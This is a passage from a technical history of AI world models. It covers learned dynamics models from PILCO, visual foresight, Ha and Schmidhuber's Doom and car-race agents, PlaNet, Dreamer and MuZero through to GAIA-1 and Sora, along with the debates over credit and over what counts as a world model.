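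In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective he last updated in February 2026, Schmidhuber (2019) claims as new in 1990 only the recurrent world model, which works when part of the environment is hidden, together with a separate controller that uses it to plan. He accepts that the idea of a mental model goes back to antiquity and that others had built neural world models since 1987, by which he means networks without memory for environments that the agent can observe fully.

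Papers from the time support LeCun's account of where the idea came from. Schmidhuber's *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) introduced his method as an extension of system identification approaches by Werbos, Jordan, Munro, Widrow, and Robinson and Fallside. Narendra is the only name on LeCun's 2022 list that is missing from Schmidhuber's.

Schmidhuber's 1990 papers also support a good part of what he now claims. They describe two recurrent networks, hidden state and learning driven by curiosity, and one of them refers to the technical report for a way to plan ahead with the model. But he may not have been the first to give such a model memory. Tony Robinson and Frank Fallside had devised the method he used to train his recurrent networks, and in 1989 they published a paper on "dynamic" networks that learned a game from rewards. How much Schmidhuber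 did first depends on how much of the game their network modelled.

Schmidhuber's February 1990 report was not the first paper to use "world model" for a neural network that predicts, because Sutton and Pinette's 1985 paper already had the phrase in its title. DeSegur reports that, in a March 2026 note, Schmidhuber described his report as the first. A claim limited to networks that take actions as input might be correct, but DeSegur does not report one.

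LeCun's argument that working systems matter more than ideas has some merit when applied to the pole-balancing results, since the best runs did not use a learned model, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out a citation. The dispute has since spread to LeCun's JEPA architecture, which Schmidhuber says he anticipated in 1992. In a reply reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*, LeCun joked that he had once written f(x) = 0 at school and had therefore invented everything.

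Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the start much earlier than either of them does. He says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s, which is true if hand-written models count. On learned models, the two rivals agree more than their tone suggests, including on what a world model is. All the work they cite from control engineering and the late 1980s concerns predictors that take the controller's action as an input.

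### Small errors in long forecasts

In a rollout, an early mistake affects every later prediction. Suppose that a model is right 98% of the time at each step and that a single wrong step ruins the forecast. The chance that a rollout of 50 steps is right all the way through is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time at each step has an 82% chance of getting through 10 steps without an error, but only a 13% chance of getting through 100. A robot that chooses ten actions a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. For a 90% chance of getting through those 50 steps without an error, its model would have to be right about 99.8% of the time at each one.

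This is known as compounding error, and the sum above is a simplified version of it. Predictions of positions and angles are rarely just right or wrong, and what matters is whether the system shrinks an existing error or magnifies it. Suppose that the model adds a new error of 1 millimetre at every step, and that each step also multiplies the error already present by a factor L:

eₙ = 1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹

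If L is 0.9, the total error never reaches 10 millimetres, however long the rollout, but if L is 1.1, it passes 1.1 metres by step 50. Errors shrink in the heated room, where a mistake about the temperature fades by a tenth every ten minutes, and grow for a pole balanced on a cart, where a slight lean becomes a fall. The same accuracy per step can therefore be ample for one task and useless for another. With a learned model, each new prediction is also likely to be worse once the rollout has drifted into situations that the training data did not cover.

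Dyna mostly avoids long rollouts. It simulates one step at a time from a state in its table, and over many such steps information passes back through the values. A wrong entry in the model can still spread errors through the values, but the model never has to predict from its own earlier predictions. Another common safeguard is to plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. This keeps the forecasts short but requires constant recalculation.

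Neither method addresses model exploitation, in which a search for the best action favours actions whose reward a flawed model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a violent shove leaves the pole upright, an optimiser will tend to find that shove, and the policy will earn reward only in the model's predictions. The problem is worst early in training, when there is little data and many different models fit it equally well.

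Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen dealt with this in 2011 by using a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Their method, PILCO ("probabilistic inference for learning control"), uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a bell curve for each prediction instead of a single value. The curve widens with distance from the recorded data.

PILCO first moves the robot roughly at random for a few seconds and fits the Gaussian process to the recorded data. It then predicts a whole trial under the current policy, carrying the distribution of possible states forward from step to step, and computes the average cost over that distribution. It uses the gradient of this average to improve the policy. When the predicted cost stops falling, the robot tries the new policy, and PILCO refits the model with the new data included.

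Averaging over plausible outcomes protects against overrated actions. For example, two plans might be scored by a penalty from 0 for success to 1 for failure. A familiar plan has a dependable penalty of 0.2. For an untried plan, the model's best single prediction is a penalty of 0, but half of the outcomes plausible under the model end in failure. A program that used only the best prediction would choose the untried plan. A program that averaged over the plausible outcomes would give that plan a penalty of 0.5 and choose the familiar one.

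Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a pendulum hanging from it. The controller could only push the cart back and forth, and had to swing the pendulum up and balance it. With no prior knowledge of the physics, PILCO learned to do this from a total of 17.5 seconds of movement. Vernade and colleagues' model-free Half-Cheetah took far more practice, though its task was harder.

The pendulum was a favourable case in that four numbers describe its state completely: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rate of turn of the pendulum. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of which directly gives the pendulum's angle. The computing needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computing.

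## Learning to act inside a model built from images, 2015 to 2023

From about 2015, researchers tried to learn dynamics models from game screens and camera images instead of the few exact measurements that PILCO had used. Some of these models predicted whole video frames years before Sora, but they took the agent's actions as input, and researchers tested them by using them for control.

### Predicting the next frame of a game

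*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) describes networks trained to predict the screens of five Atari games. For training, the researchers recorded about 500,000 frames of each game played by DQN, DeepMind's model-free game-playing program, which made 30% of its moves at random. The network compresses the recent frames into a list of 2,048 numbers, changes those numbers according to the player's move, and expands the result into the next full-colour frame.

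The team also trained a version that did not receive the player's moves. Its average error per pixel was nearly as low in most of the games, because the player's character covers so little of the screen. To test which predictions were useful for playing, the researchers gave DQN predicted frames instead of real ones and restarted the prediction from real frames at regular intervals. With the models that received the moves, DQN scored almost as well as usual when the predictions ran for only a few steps. In three of the five games, it still scored far better than random play when they ran for 100 steps. With the version that did not receive the moves, DQN did much worse on long predictions than the small difference in pixel error would suggest.

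Pixel error also explains why the better models often lost the bullets in Space Invaders. A bullet can end the game, but it covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the error.

Oh and colleagues then used a model to help DQN explore. The program predicted the result of each possible move and chose the one that led to the least familiar frame, instead of exploring at random. In Freeway, where the player must cross a busy road, random exploration took about 460,000 steps to reach the first reward and the guided version took 86. Final scores improved in three of the five games, most in Q*bert, where the average rose from 3,876 to 8,238. Using the real game program in place of the learned model gave a similar average of 7,969.

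### A robot that plans by predicting video

*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) applied the idea to real robot arms. Ten arms pushed hundreds of objects around in bins, about 50,000 times and mostly at random, while cameras recorded the results. A network learned from these recordings, without object labels or rewards, to predict how each pixel of a small image would move for a given arm movement.

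To set a task, a person clicks on a point on an object and on the place where it should go. The robot then works out a push:

1. The program draws 40 candidate movements at random.
2. For each one, the model predicts about 0.8 seconds of video and gives the probability that the marked point reaches its goal.
3. The program keeps the best 10 candidates, draws 40 new ones similar to them and repeats this for four rounds.
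4. The arm starts the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and the program plans again, this time with a quicker search.

The program compares the predicted positions of the marked point and ignores the rest of the frame. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method, explains that comparing whole frames with a picture of the goal works badly because the arm and its shadow take up much of the image. The planner therefore tends to match the arm's position and neglect the object.

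In the first tests, which mostly used objects new to the model, the marked points started an average of 5.1 pixels from their goals in an image 64 pixels wide. Random movements reduced the distance to 4.05 pixels, a simple rule that kept pushing toward the goal reduced it to 3.19, and planning with the model reduced it to 2.52. Planning with the model was only modestly better than the simple rule, but it didn't require a calibrated camera, as the rule did. The method failed when the arm moved in front of the object, because the marked point was then on the arm and the program planned to bring the arm to the goal.

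Ebert and colleagues dealt with this by letting the model copy pixels from earlier frames, so that an object could reappear after the arm had passed. They also trained a second network to find the marked object again after each movement. For pushes of 15 centimetres, the robot succeeded 83% of the time with or without the second network. For pushes of 30 centimetres, it succeeded 66% of the time with the network and 20% when it relied on the model's own forecasts of where the object had gone. This is another case of compounding error, which the second network reduced by locating the object in new camera images.

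On 16 harder tasks, including folding cloth, a single model succeeded in 75% of trials, while a hand-programmed routine that gripped the object, lifted it and carried it to the goal succeeded in 18.75%. Neither used the second network in these trials. The model could also predict how a pair of shorts would fold, although the only cloth in its training data was towels.

These were literally video models as well as learned dynamics models. Sora came more than seven years after the first robot experiments with them.

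### Ha and Schmidhuber's three networks

Predicting full images is slow, and much of the computation goes into details that don't matter for the task. In the 2018 paper *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber divided the work among three networks and predicted compressed versions of the images. They tested the system on two games, a car race seen from above and a room in the shooting game Doom.

| Part | Job | Parameters, car race | Parameters, Doom |
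|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor | Turns each image into a short list of numbers | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| Predictor | Forecasts the next list from the current one and the action | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| Controller | Chooses the action | 867 | 1,088 |

The compressor and the predictor together make up what the paper calls the world model. For the car race, a program first played 10,000 episodes at random. The compressor learned from these recordings to reduce each image of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers from which it could rebuild the image approximately. The predictor, a recurrent network, then learned to estimate

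P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

Here z is the compressed image, a is the action and h is the network's memory of what came before. The network outputs a blend of five bell curves so that it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. Each of the two networks took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor, and neither received any information about rewards.

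The controller has three outputs, for steering, accelerating and braking. Each is a weighted sum of the 32 numbers in z and the 256 numbers in h, plus a constant, so the controller has 3 × 288 weights and 3 constants, or 867 parameters. With so few parameters, Ha and Schmidhuber could train it by an evolutionary method. In each generation, 64 variants drove 16 times each, and the program based the next generation on the variants that scored best. After 1,800 generations, the best controller averaged just over the 900 points that count as solving the task.

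To find out what the predictor contributed, they also trained controllers that received only the compressed image:

| Controller's input | Average score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| Compressed image | 632 ± 251 |
| Compressed image, with a larger controller | 788 ± 141 |
| Compressed image and the predictor's memory | 906 ± 21 |

Without the predictor, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. The best score on the public leaderboard had been 838. The gain from adding the predictor may not come from prediction alone, because its hidden state, h, also carries information about earlier frames, which a controller that receives only the current image lacks.

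In the car race, the controller trained in the real game, and the predictor only supplied a useful summary of the situation. Unlike Dyna, the program didn't roll the predictor forward to compare actions or to provide practice.

The predictor had a much larger role in Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the other side of a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the predictor to forecast the player's death as well as the next compressed image, so that it could stand in for the game. The controller practised entirely inside these forecasts, which they called a dream. In the real game, it then survived for 1,092 steps on average. The task counts as solved at 750, and the best score on the leaderboard was 820.

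Ha and Schmidhuber never trained a controller in the real Doom game, so they had no score without the predictor to compare with this one. A player that moved at random survived for about 210 steps.

### How the Doom controller exploited its model

Early versions of the controller exploited errors in the predictor. In some runs, their movements kept the simulated monsters from firing at all, and in others they put out fireballs that were already forming, neither of which is possible in the real game. The predictor had learned only from random play, so its forecasts could be wrong when the controller moved in unusual ways, and the evolutionary search rewarded any movement that led to a long predicted life. The controller also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine.

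Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable by means of a setting called temperature, written τ. Suppose that the predictor gives a 10% chance that a monster will fire. The program adjusts this chance before it decides what happens next:

adjusted chance = 0.1^(1/τ) / (0.1^(1/τ) + 0.9^(1/τ))

At a temperature of 1, the chance that the monster fires stays at 10%. It falls to about 1% at 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at 0.1, and rises to 13% at 1.15. Higher temperatures also widen each bell curve, which makes the fireballs' paths less regular.

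Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the dream but did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. The dream had no fireballs, so the controller had never needed to dodge one. As the temperature rose, the dream score fell and the gap closed. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the dream. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the controller learned less from it.

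The temperature with the highest dream score, 0.10, has the lowest real-game score in the table. Finding the best temperature therefore requires testing in the real game, although the method reduces the amount of practice needed there.

Other researchers used different protections. PILCO averaged over many plausible outcomes. Ha and Schmidhuber thought uncertainty estimates like PILCO's helped but did not fully solve the problem. Ebert and colleagues had their planner reject any movement outside the range the robot had tried in training, so the model never had to predict the results of unfamiliar actions.

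### Memory and chance in PlaNet

Random play was enough to train the Doom and racing models because a player encounters most of what matters early in both games. But random actions will hardly ever make a robot walk if it has to stand up first. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which starts with five random episodes, then alternates between training its model and using it to act and collect more data.

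PlaNet's model has a design that its successors kept, the recurrent state-space model. It splits the latent state into two parts:

| Component | Formula |
|---|---|
| Memory | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) |
| Random part | sₜ ~ p(sₜ \| hₜ) |
| Image | oₜ ~ p(oₜ \| hₜ, sₜ) |
| Reward | rₜ ~ p(rₜ \| hₜ, sₜ) |

The memory h is a list of 200 numbers that the network calculates, without randomness, from the previous state and action. The random part s has 30 numbers, which the program draws from bell curves whose centres and widths depend on h.

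The random and deterministic parts of the state each make up for a weakness in the other. A purely random state tends to lose information because the program draws new numbers at every step. This matters in one of the test tasks, where the cart that balances a pole can roll out of the camera's view and the model has to keep track of it. A purely deterministic state retains such information but can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit the errors in a single forecast. When Hafner and colleagues removed either part, performance fell, and without the random part the agent didn't learn at all.

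During training, the network estimates s twice. The first estimate uses only the memory, as it would in a forecast, and the second also uses the new camera image. Training reduces three quantities together:

error in the rebuilt image + error in the reward + distance between the two estimates of s

The third term trains the model to forecast by pulling its estimate from before an image arrives towards its estimate from afterwards. The agent has no future images when it plans, so it uses the earlier kind of estimate at every step.

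PlaNet has no policy network. Before each action, it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, adds up the reward the model predicts for each, keeps the best 100 and samples new sequences near those. It does this ten times, then carries out one action and plans again. Each decision takes 120,000 predicted steps, which is practical only because the model predicts latent states without generating images.

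Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet on six simulated tasks with D4PG, a strong model-free method that also learned from images:

| Task | PlaNet, 1,000 episodes | D4PG, 100,000 episodes | Planning with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 821 | 862 | 850 |
| Reach a target | 832 | 967 | 964 |
| Run (Half-Cheetah) | 662 | 524 | 656 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 700 | 985 | 825 |
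| Catch a ball in a cup | 930 | 980 | 993 |
| Walk | 951 | 968 | 994 |

D4PG scored higher on five of the six tasks but used a hundred times as many episodes. The last column shows how the same planner performed with the simulator's exact physics instead of a learned model. With the learned model, it did just as well on the running task but scored about 15% lower on the object-spinning task.

### Practice in imagination: Dreamer

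PlaNet searches through thousands of action sequences before every action, which takes a lot of computation, and it plans only twelve steps ahead. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, which keeps PlaNet's kind of model but uses it to train a policy, as Dyna did.

The program takes a latent state from the agent's real past and rolls the model forward from there. At each step, a policy network (the "actor") picks the action and the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. A second network, the "critic", estimates the total reward still to come, including rewards after the rollout ends. Dreamer combines the two sources in one target:

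Vₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁ ]

Here v is the critic's estimate of the next state's value, Vₜ₊₁ is the value calculated from the rest of the rollout, and λ sets the weight on each. Suppose the immediate reward is 0, v is 4 and Vₜ₊₁ is 6. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6) = 4.5. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise them. When actions are continuous, the actor learns from gradients that pass back through the model, much as Nguyen and Widrow's truck controller did thirty years earlier.

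This practice takes little compute because it happens in the latent state. The second version of Dreamer could run 2,500 imagined rollouts at once on one graphics processor, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020).

Several features of the design make it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the model. The rollouts are short and begin in situations that really occurred. If the policy does exploit a flaw, the same behaviour will fail in the real environment, and the failure becomes training data. The actor and critic also cannot alter the model. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) explained in *DayDreamer* that the model's predictions would otherwise become too optimistic, since training could raise the predicted reward by changing the predictions instead of the behaviour.

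Wu and colleagues ran Dreamer on four real robots without a simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and received rewards for being upright, for holding its legs in a standing pose and for moving forward. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a pole, and within 10 more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get back up quickly after hard ones. SAC, a model-free method, learned only to roll over in the same time. The published training curve is from a single run, and people had to carry the robot back whenever it reached the edge of the training area.

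A robot arm had to move balls from one bin to another, using a camera image and its joint positions as input. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin and earned 10 for placing it in the other bin. After 8 hours, the arm was moving 2.5 balls a minute, which Wu and colleagues describe as approaching the speed of a person with a joystick. Two model-free methods learned only to pick up a ball and drop it straight back into the same bin. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) counts the project as an early case of this kind of world model working outside simulation.

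The third version of Dreamer appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in *Nature* in April 2025. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Dreamer was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a staged series of lessons. To get a diamond, a player must gather materials and make a series of tools in the right order. Scientific American (2025) reported that Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find one, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned the task from recordings alone.

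### MuZero and the missing picture

PlaNet and Dreamer learn to reconstruct images, but they use the reconstructions only for training. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which does not reconstruct images. MuZero extended AlphaZero to games whose rules it was not given.

MuZero's model has three functions:

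s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go from there. To choose a move, MuZero applies the second function repeatedly to build a tree of possible continuations, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

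During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs its model through the same actions for five steps and compares the model's output with what happened. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, and the predicted moves should match those the tree search preferred. The predicted values should match the final result or, in Atari games, the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate. Training never compares the hidden state with the screen, so MuZero can treat two screens that differ only in their background as the same.

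MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though only AlphaZero had the exact rules. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, a little higher than that of the previous best program, which was model-free.

There is strong evidence that in Go, MuZero's model predicts the consequences of actions and doesn't just help to train a good policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and its search remained as good as a search with the true rules. In Atari games, however, scores levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with only one, because the policy had already learned most of what the search could offer.

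Unlike Schmidhuber's 1990 model, MuZero does not have to predict all the agent's inputs, because it predicts long-term value as well as immediate reward. An action that leads to lower rewards later has a lower value now, so the hidden state has to contain the information needed to predict those later rewards.

The drawback is that the model serves only one purpose. If the goal of the game changed, the hidden state might lack details that the new goal required. The visual foresight robot, by contrast, could take on a new task whenever someone clicked on a different point, because its model predicted all the pixels. Ha and Schmidhuber described the same trade-off. Their compressor was reusable because it learned without rewards, but it reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom and missed parts of the road in the car race.

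MuZero is therefore hard to fit under any definition of "world model" that requires a picture of the world. It still meets the older definition of a learned dynamics model, even though its state is a representation learned in training. Craik's favourite example of a model, the tide predictor, also did not resemble the sea.

### What the systems had in common

All these models took the agent's action as an input, and most researchers in the field would have had little use for a world model that didn't. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, even treats "world models" and model-based reinforcement learning as synonyms, for simplicity.

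Each model was trained on data from its own task, or at least from the same robot, so what it learned was narrow. Dreamer's third version handled 150 tasks with the same settings, but it learned each task separately. In one earlier PlaNet experiment, a single agent learned all six tasks, though more slowly than six separate agents.

Most of the models were also small. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing system had about 4.8 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as the largest driving-video generator that Besnier and colleagues trained. PlaNet trained in 10 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. MuZero needed more training, with 20 billion frames of play for its main Atari results.

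Researchers judged the models mainly by what the agent achieved with them, usually the reward it earned and, for visual foresight, how close the object came to its goal. The Doom model often got the number of monsters wrong, but the controller still learned to survive.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint on the third version of Dreamer, ends by suggesting that future agents could learn about the world from internet videos, which seldom come with a record of the actions taken.

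## When video generators were called world simulators, 2023 and 2024

The Dreamer preprint of January 2023 left learning from internet video for future agents. Over the next thirteen months, three companies applied the language of world models to large video generators. Wayve, a British self-driving company, was the first, and its model still took the driver's actions as an input. Runway, which makes video-generation tools, then published a definition of "world model" that includes neither an agent nor its actions. In February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards a general simulator of the physical world.

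### GAIA-1, a video generator with a steering input

Wayve announced GAIA-1 in June 2023. The Decoder's *GAIA-1 is a generative AI model for autonomous driving* quotes the company as calling it a "true world model" rather than a "standard generative video model", because it had learned concepts such as vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Wayve offered long, plausible driving videos as evidence, but any good video generator could be called a world model on that basis. A better reason to call GAIA-1 one was that it took the car's speed and steering as inputs.

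Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, explained how the system worked that autumn. They trained it on 4,700 hours of driving that Wayve had recorded in London between 2019 and 2023, about 420 million images. One network turns each image into 576 codes, each chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192. For every time step, the training sequence contains 32 codes for text, the 576 codes for the image and two numbers for the action, which are the car's speed and the curvature of its path. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then learns to predict each image code from what came before it. Training reduces

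loss = −Σ log p(image code | earlier image codes, text, earlier speeds and curvatures)

If the transformer gives a probability of 0.5 to the code that actually comes next, that code adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. A separate diffusion model turns the predicted codes into smooth video.

Hu and colleagues call the transformer the world model and the diffusion model the video decoder. The transformer has 6.5 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as Ha and Schmidhuber's whole racing system, and the decoder has another 2.6 billion. The version Wayve showed in June had one billion, according to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*. Training the transformer took 15 days on 64 graphics processors.

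GAIA-1's action input was optional. Its transformer received actions in 40% of its training examples, text in another 40% and neither in the rest. When given speed and curvature, GAIA-1 is a learned dynamics model in the older sense, except that it doesn't predict reward. Without them, it generates the driver's behaviour along with the traffic. From the same opening clip of a roundabout, it generated one future in which the car went straight on and another in which it turned right.

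To show that the steering worked, Hu and colleagues started from a recorded clip and forced the car to the left or right at constant speed. The generated view shifted to match, and in one video an oncoming car swerved to avoid a collision. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could extrapolate, because its training data came from expert drivers and contained no such steering mistakes. But the recordings could not confirm that the other car would have swerved. A model trained only on safe driving may predict that other drivers always get out of the way, and a policy trained inside it could learn to rely on that.

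The GAIA-1 paper defines a world model much as reinforcement learning researchers did, as a predictor that an agent uses "to understand the consequences of its actions", and lists planning and simulated practice among its uses. But the paper's results are a scaling curve and sample videos, with no planner or trained policy, and GAIA-1 could not yet run in real time. In the press release from Wayve (2023), Yann LeCun, an investor in the company, nevertheless called it "an impressive demonstration" of how well world models and planning work for driving. Wayve kept the action input in the next version, *GAIA-2* (2025), which lists the vehicle's motion among its inputs.

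### Runway's definition

On 11 December 2023, Runway announced a long-term research effort on what it called general world models. *Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) defined a world model as a system that represents an environment internally and can simulate what will happen there. This definition does not mention an agent's actions, unlike the older one still used in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, which describes prediction "based on the sequence of actions that an agent is performing".

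Germanidis described earlier research as limited to toy worlds, such as video games, and narrow contexts, such as driving. He considered Runway's video generator, Gen-2, a "very early and limited" form of general world model because it had to develop some understanding of physics and motion to make realistic clips. Gen-2 still had trouble with complicated object and camera movements.

In the same announcement, Runway said that general world models would still have to produce consistent maps of an environment, let something move around and interact in it, and include realistic models of how people behave. Runway thus kept interaction as a goal but dropped it from the definition, which allowed a company to have an early world model before anyone could act in it.

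### How Sora makes a video

OpenAI published the Sora report on 15 February 2024. Like the driving generator of Besnier and colleagues, Sora is a diffusion model that works on compressed video. The compression network shrinks each clip in time, height and width. The program then cuts the result into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. For example, if a compressed clip had 20 time slices, each 30 cells high and 40 wide, and each patch covered two slices and an area of two by two cells, the clip would become 10 × 15 × 20 = 3,000 patches. OpenAI did not publish the real sizes, the number of parameters or the amount of training data.

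The patches serve the same role as pieces of words in a language model. During training, a transformer learns to restore noisy patches using a written caption. To make a new video, the program arranges patches of pure noise in a grid of the desired shape, and the transformer cleans them up to fit the user's text. A wide grid gives a widescreen video, and a grid with a single time slice gives a still picture.

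Captioned video was scarce, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the whole training set. A GPT language model expands users' short prompts into long descriptions before they go to Sora.

Sora works on all the frames of a clip together. According to OpenAI's *Sora*, the page that introduced the model to the public, this keeps a person or object the same even after it has been out of view for a while. But it also means that an agent can't look at the result partway through a clip and choose what to do next. GAIA-1, by contrast, generates one frame after another and can take a new speed and curvature at each step. Sora can also extend a video backwards. OpenAI showed three videos with different beginnings and the same ending, which is useful to a video editor but not to a robot.

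OpenAI's Sora report uses "world simulators" in its title and "simulators" in its text. "World models" appears only in the reference list, as the title of Ha and Schmidhuber's paper. OpenAI cited that paper as earlier work on generating video with recurrent networks and did not mention the controller that drove the car.

Others soon began using the language of world models to discuss video generators. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a news item about Sora's launch, asked whether Sora had learned a world model. By May 2024, researchers had written a long survey, *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), whose subtitle uses Runway's phrase "general world models". Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, counted publications and found that mentions of world models had been fairly steady since 2018 and rose sharply from 2024. They attribute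 the rise to progress in video generation. Counting mentions can't show how much of the rise was new work and how much was video research under a new name.

### What had changed

| | Older sense, as in Dreamer | GAIA-1 | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent's own experience of its task | 4,700 hours of expert driving in London | Captioned videos and images, amount unpublished |
| Actions | An input at every step | Speed and curvature, optional | None, but a caption for the clip |
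| Reward | Predicted by the model | None | None |
| Who uses the output | A policy or a planner | Engineers who train and test driving software | Artists, designers and filmmakers |
| Success | Reward earned in the real task | Low prediction error, realistic and steerable video | Realistic video that fits the caption |

The kind of data changed more than the amount. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames, nearly fifty times as many images as GAIA-1 was trained on. But MuZero generated those frames by playing, so it could try a move and record the result. A network trained on other people's footage has data only on what those people chose to do and film.

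Leaving out the actions was not entirely new either, since Sutton and Pinette's 1985 maze network had no action input. But a program that chose the turns used that network, while Sora had no such program.

The missing reward may not matter much if a model predicts what each action leads to, because someone can add a way of scoring the results afterwards. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor for the car race learned without rewards, and the robots in the visual foresight experiments got their goals from a person's click on the screen.

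The main users of the output were now people. OpenAI first gave access to testers who looked for possible harms and to visual artists, designers and filmmakers, although it also wrote that it eventually wanted models to help with tasks that involve acting in the physical world. Success now depended on whether a video looked right to a viewer and matched the caption, and a wrong prediction meant that a filmmaker had to try again. Someone judging a video by its appearance could easily miss that the model had no action input. Leaving out that input had made little difference to the pixel error of Oh and colleagues' Atari models in most games.

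### The argument of the Sora report

OpenAI's case for calling video generators simulators has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To predict varied video well, a network has to pick up regularities of the physical world.
2. Larger networks with more training predict video better.
3. Therefore, continued scaling is a promising path to a general simulator of the physical world.

The report leaves the first premise mostly unstated. Runway's *Universal World Simulator* (2025) later stated it directly: "To predict the next frame, a video model must learn how the world works."

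OpenAI's evidence for the second was a set of videos that Sora made from the same prompts and starting noise at different stages of training. Their quality improved markedly as more computing power went into training. The report also lists abilities that nobody built in, which OpenAI called "purely phenomena of scale". When the camera moves, people and scenery shift as they would in three dimensions. People, animals and objects often persist when they are hidden or leave the frame. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man who eats a burger leaves bite marks. Given a caption that mentions Minecraft, Sora generates footage of the game, controlling the player and drawing the world at the same time.

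OpenAI also admitted many failures. Glass didn't shatter properly, objects appeared from nowhere and long videos became incoherent. Food didn't always change when someone ate it, so a person might bite a cookie and leave it whole. The model could mix up left and right, and it had trouble following a specified camera path. OpenAI proposed further scaling to address these faults.

### Does good prediction require physics?

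There is a good argument for the first premise. If a camera circles a house, every frame shows the same few walls and windows, so a network that represents the house as a solid object needs to store less information to predict the video than one that memorises each view. With enough varied footage, the network can't memorise everything, and learning the regularities that videos share is the best way to reduce its error.

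Those regularities need not be causes, however. Suppose that a car has passed a certain crossing 100 times, with these results:

| What the driver did | Someone then stepped out | Nobody did | Share with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed down | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Kept going | 2 | 72 | 3% |

Perhaps the drivers slowed because they had noticed someone at the kerb, outside the camera's view. In that case, someone will step out on 20% of passes whatever the driver does. Or perhaps people at this crossing wait for a car to slow before they cross, so slowing causes them to step out. The recordings are the same either way, but what would happen if the driver decided to keep going depends on which explanation is right.

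Statisticians write the first quantity as P(outcome | action), which is how often the outcome followed the action. They write the second as P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if someone sets the action deliberately. A network that fits these recordings perfectly has learned the 69% and the 3%. If drivers slow because of people they have already seen, a planner that used those numbers to avoid pedestrians would keep going instead of slowing.

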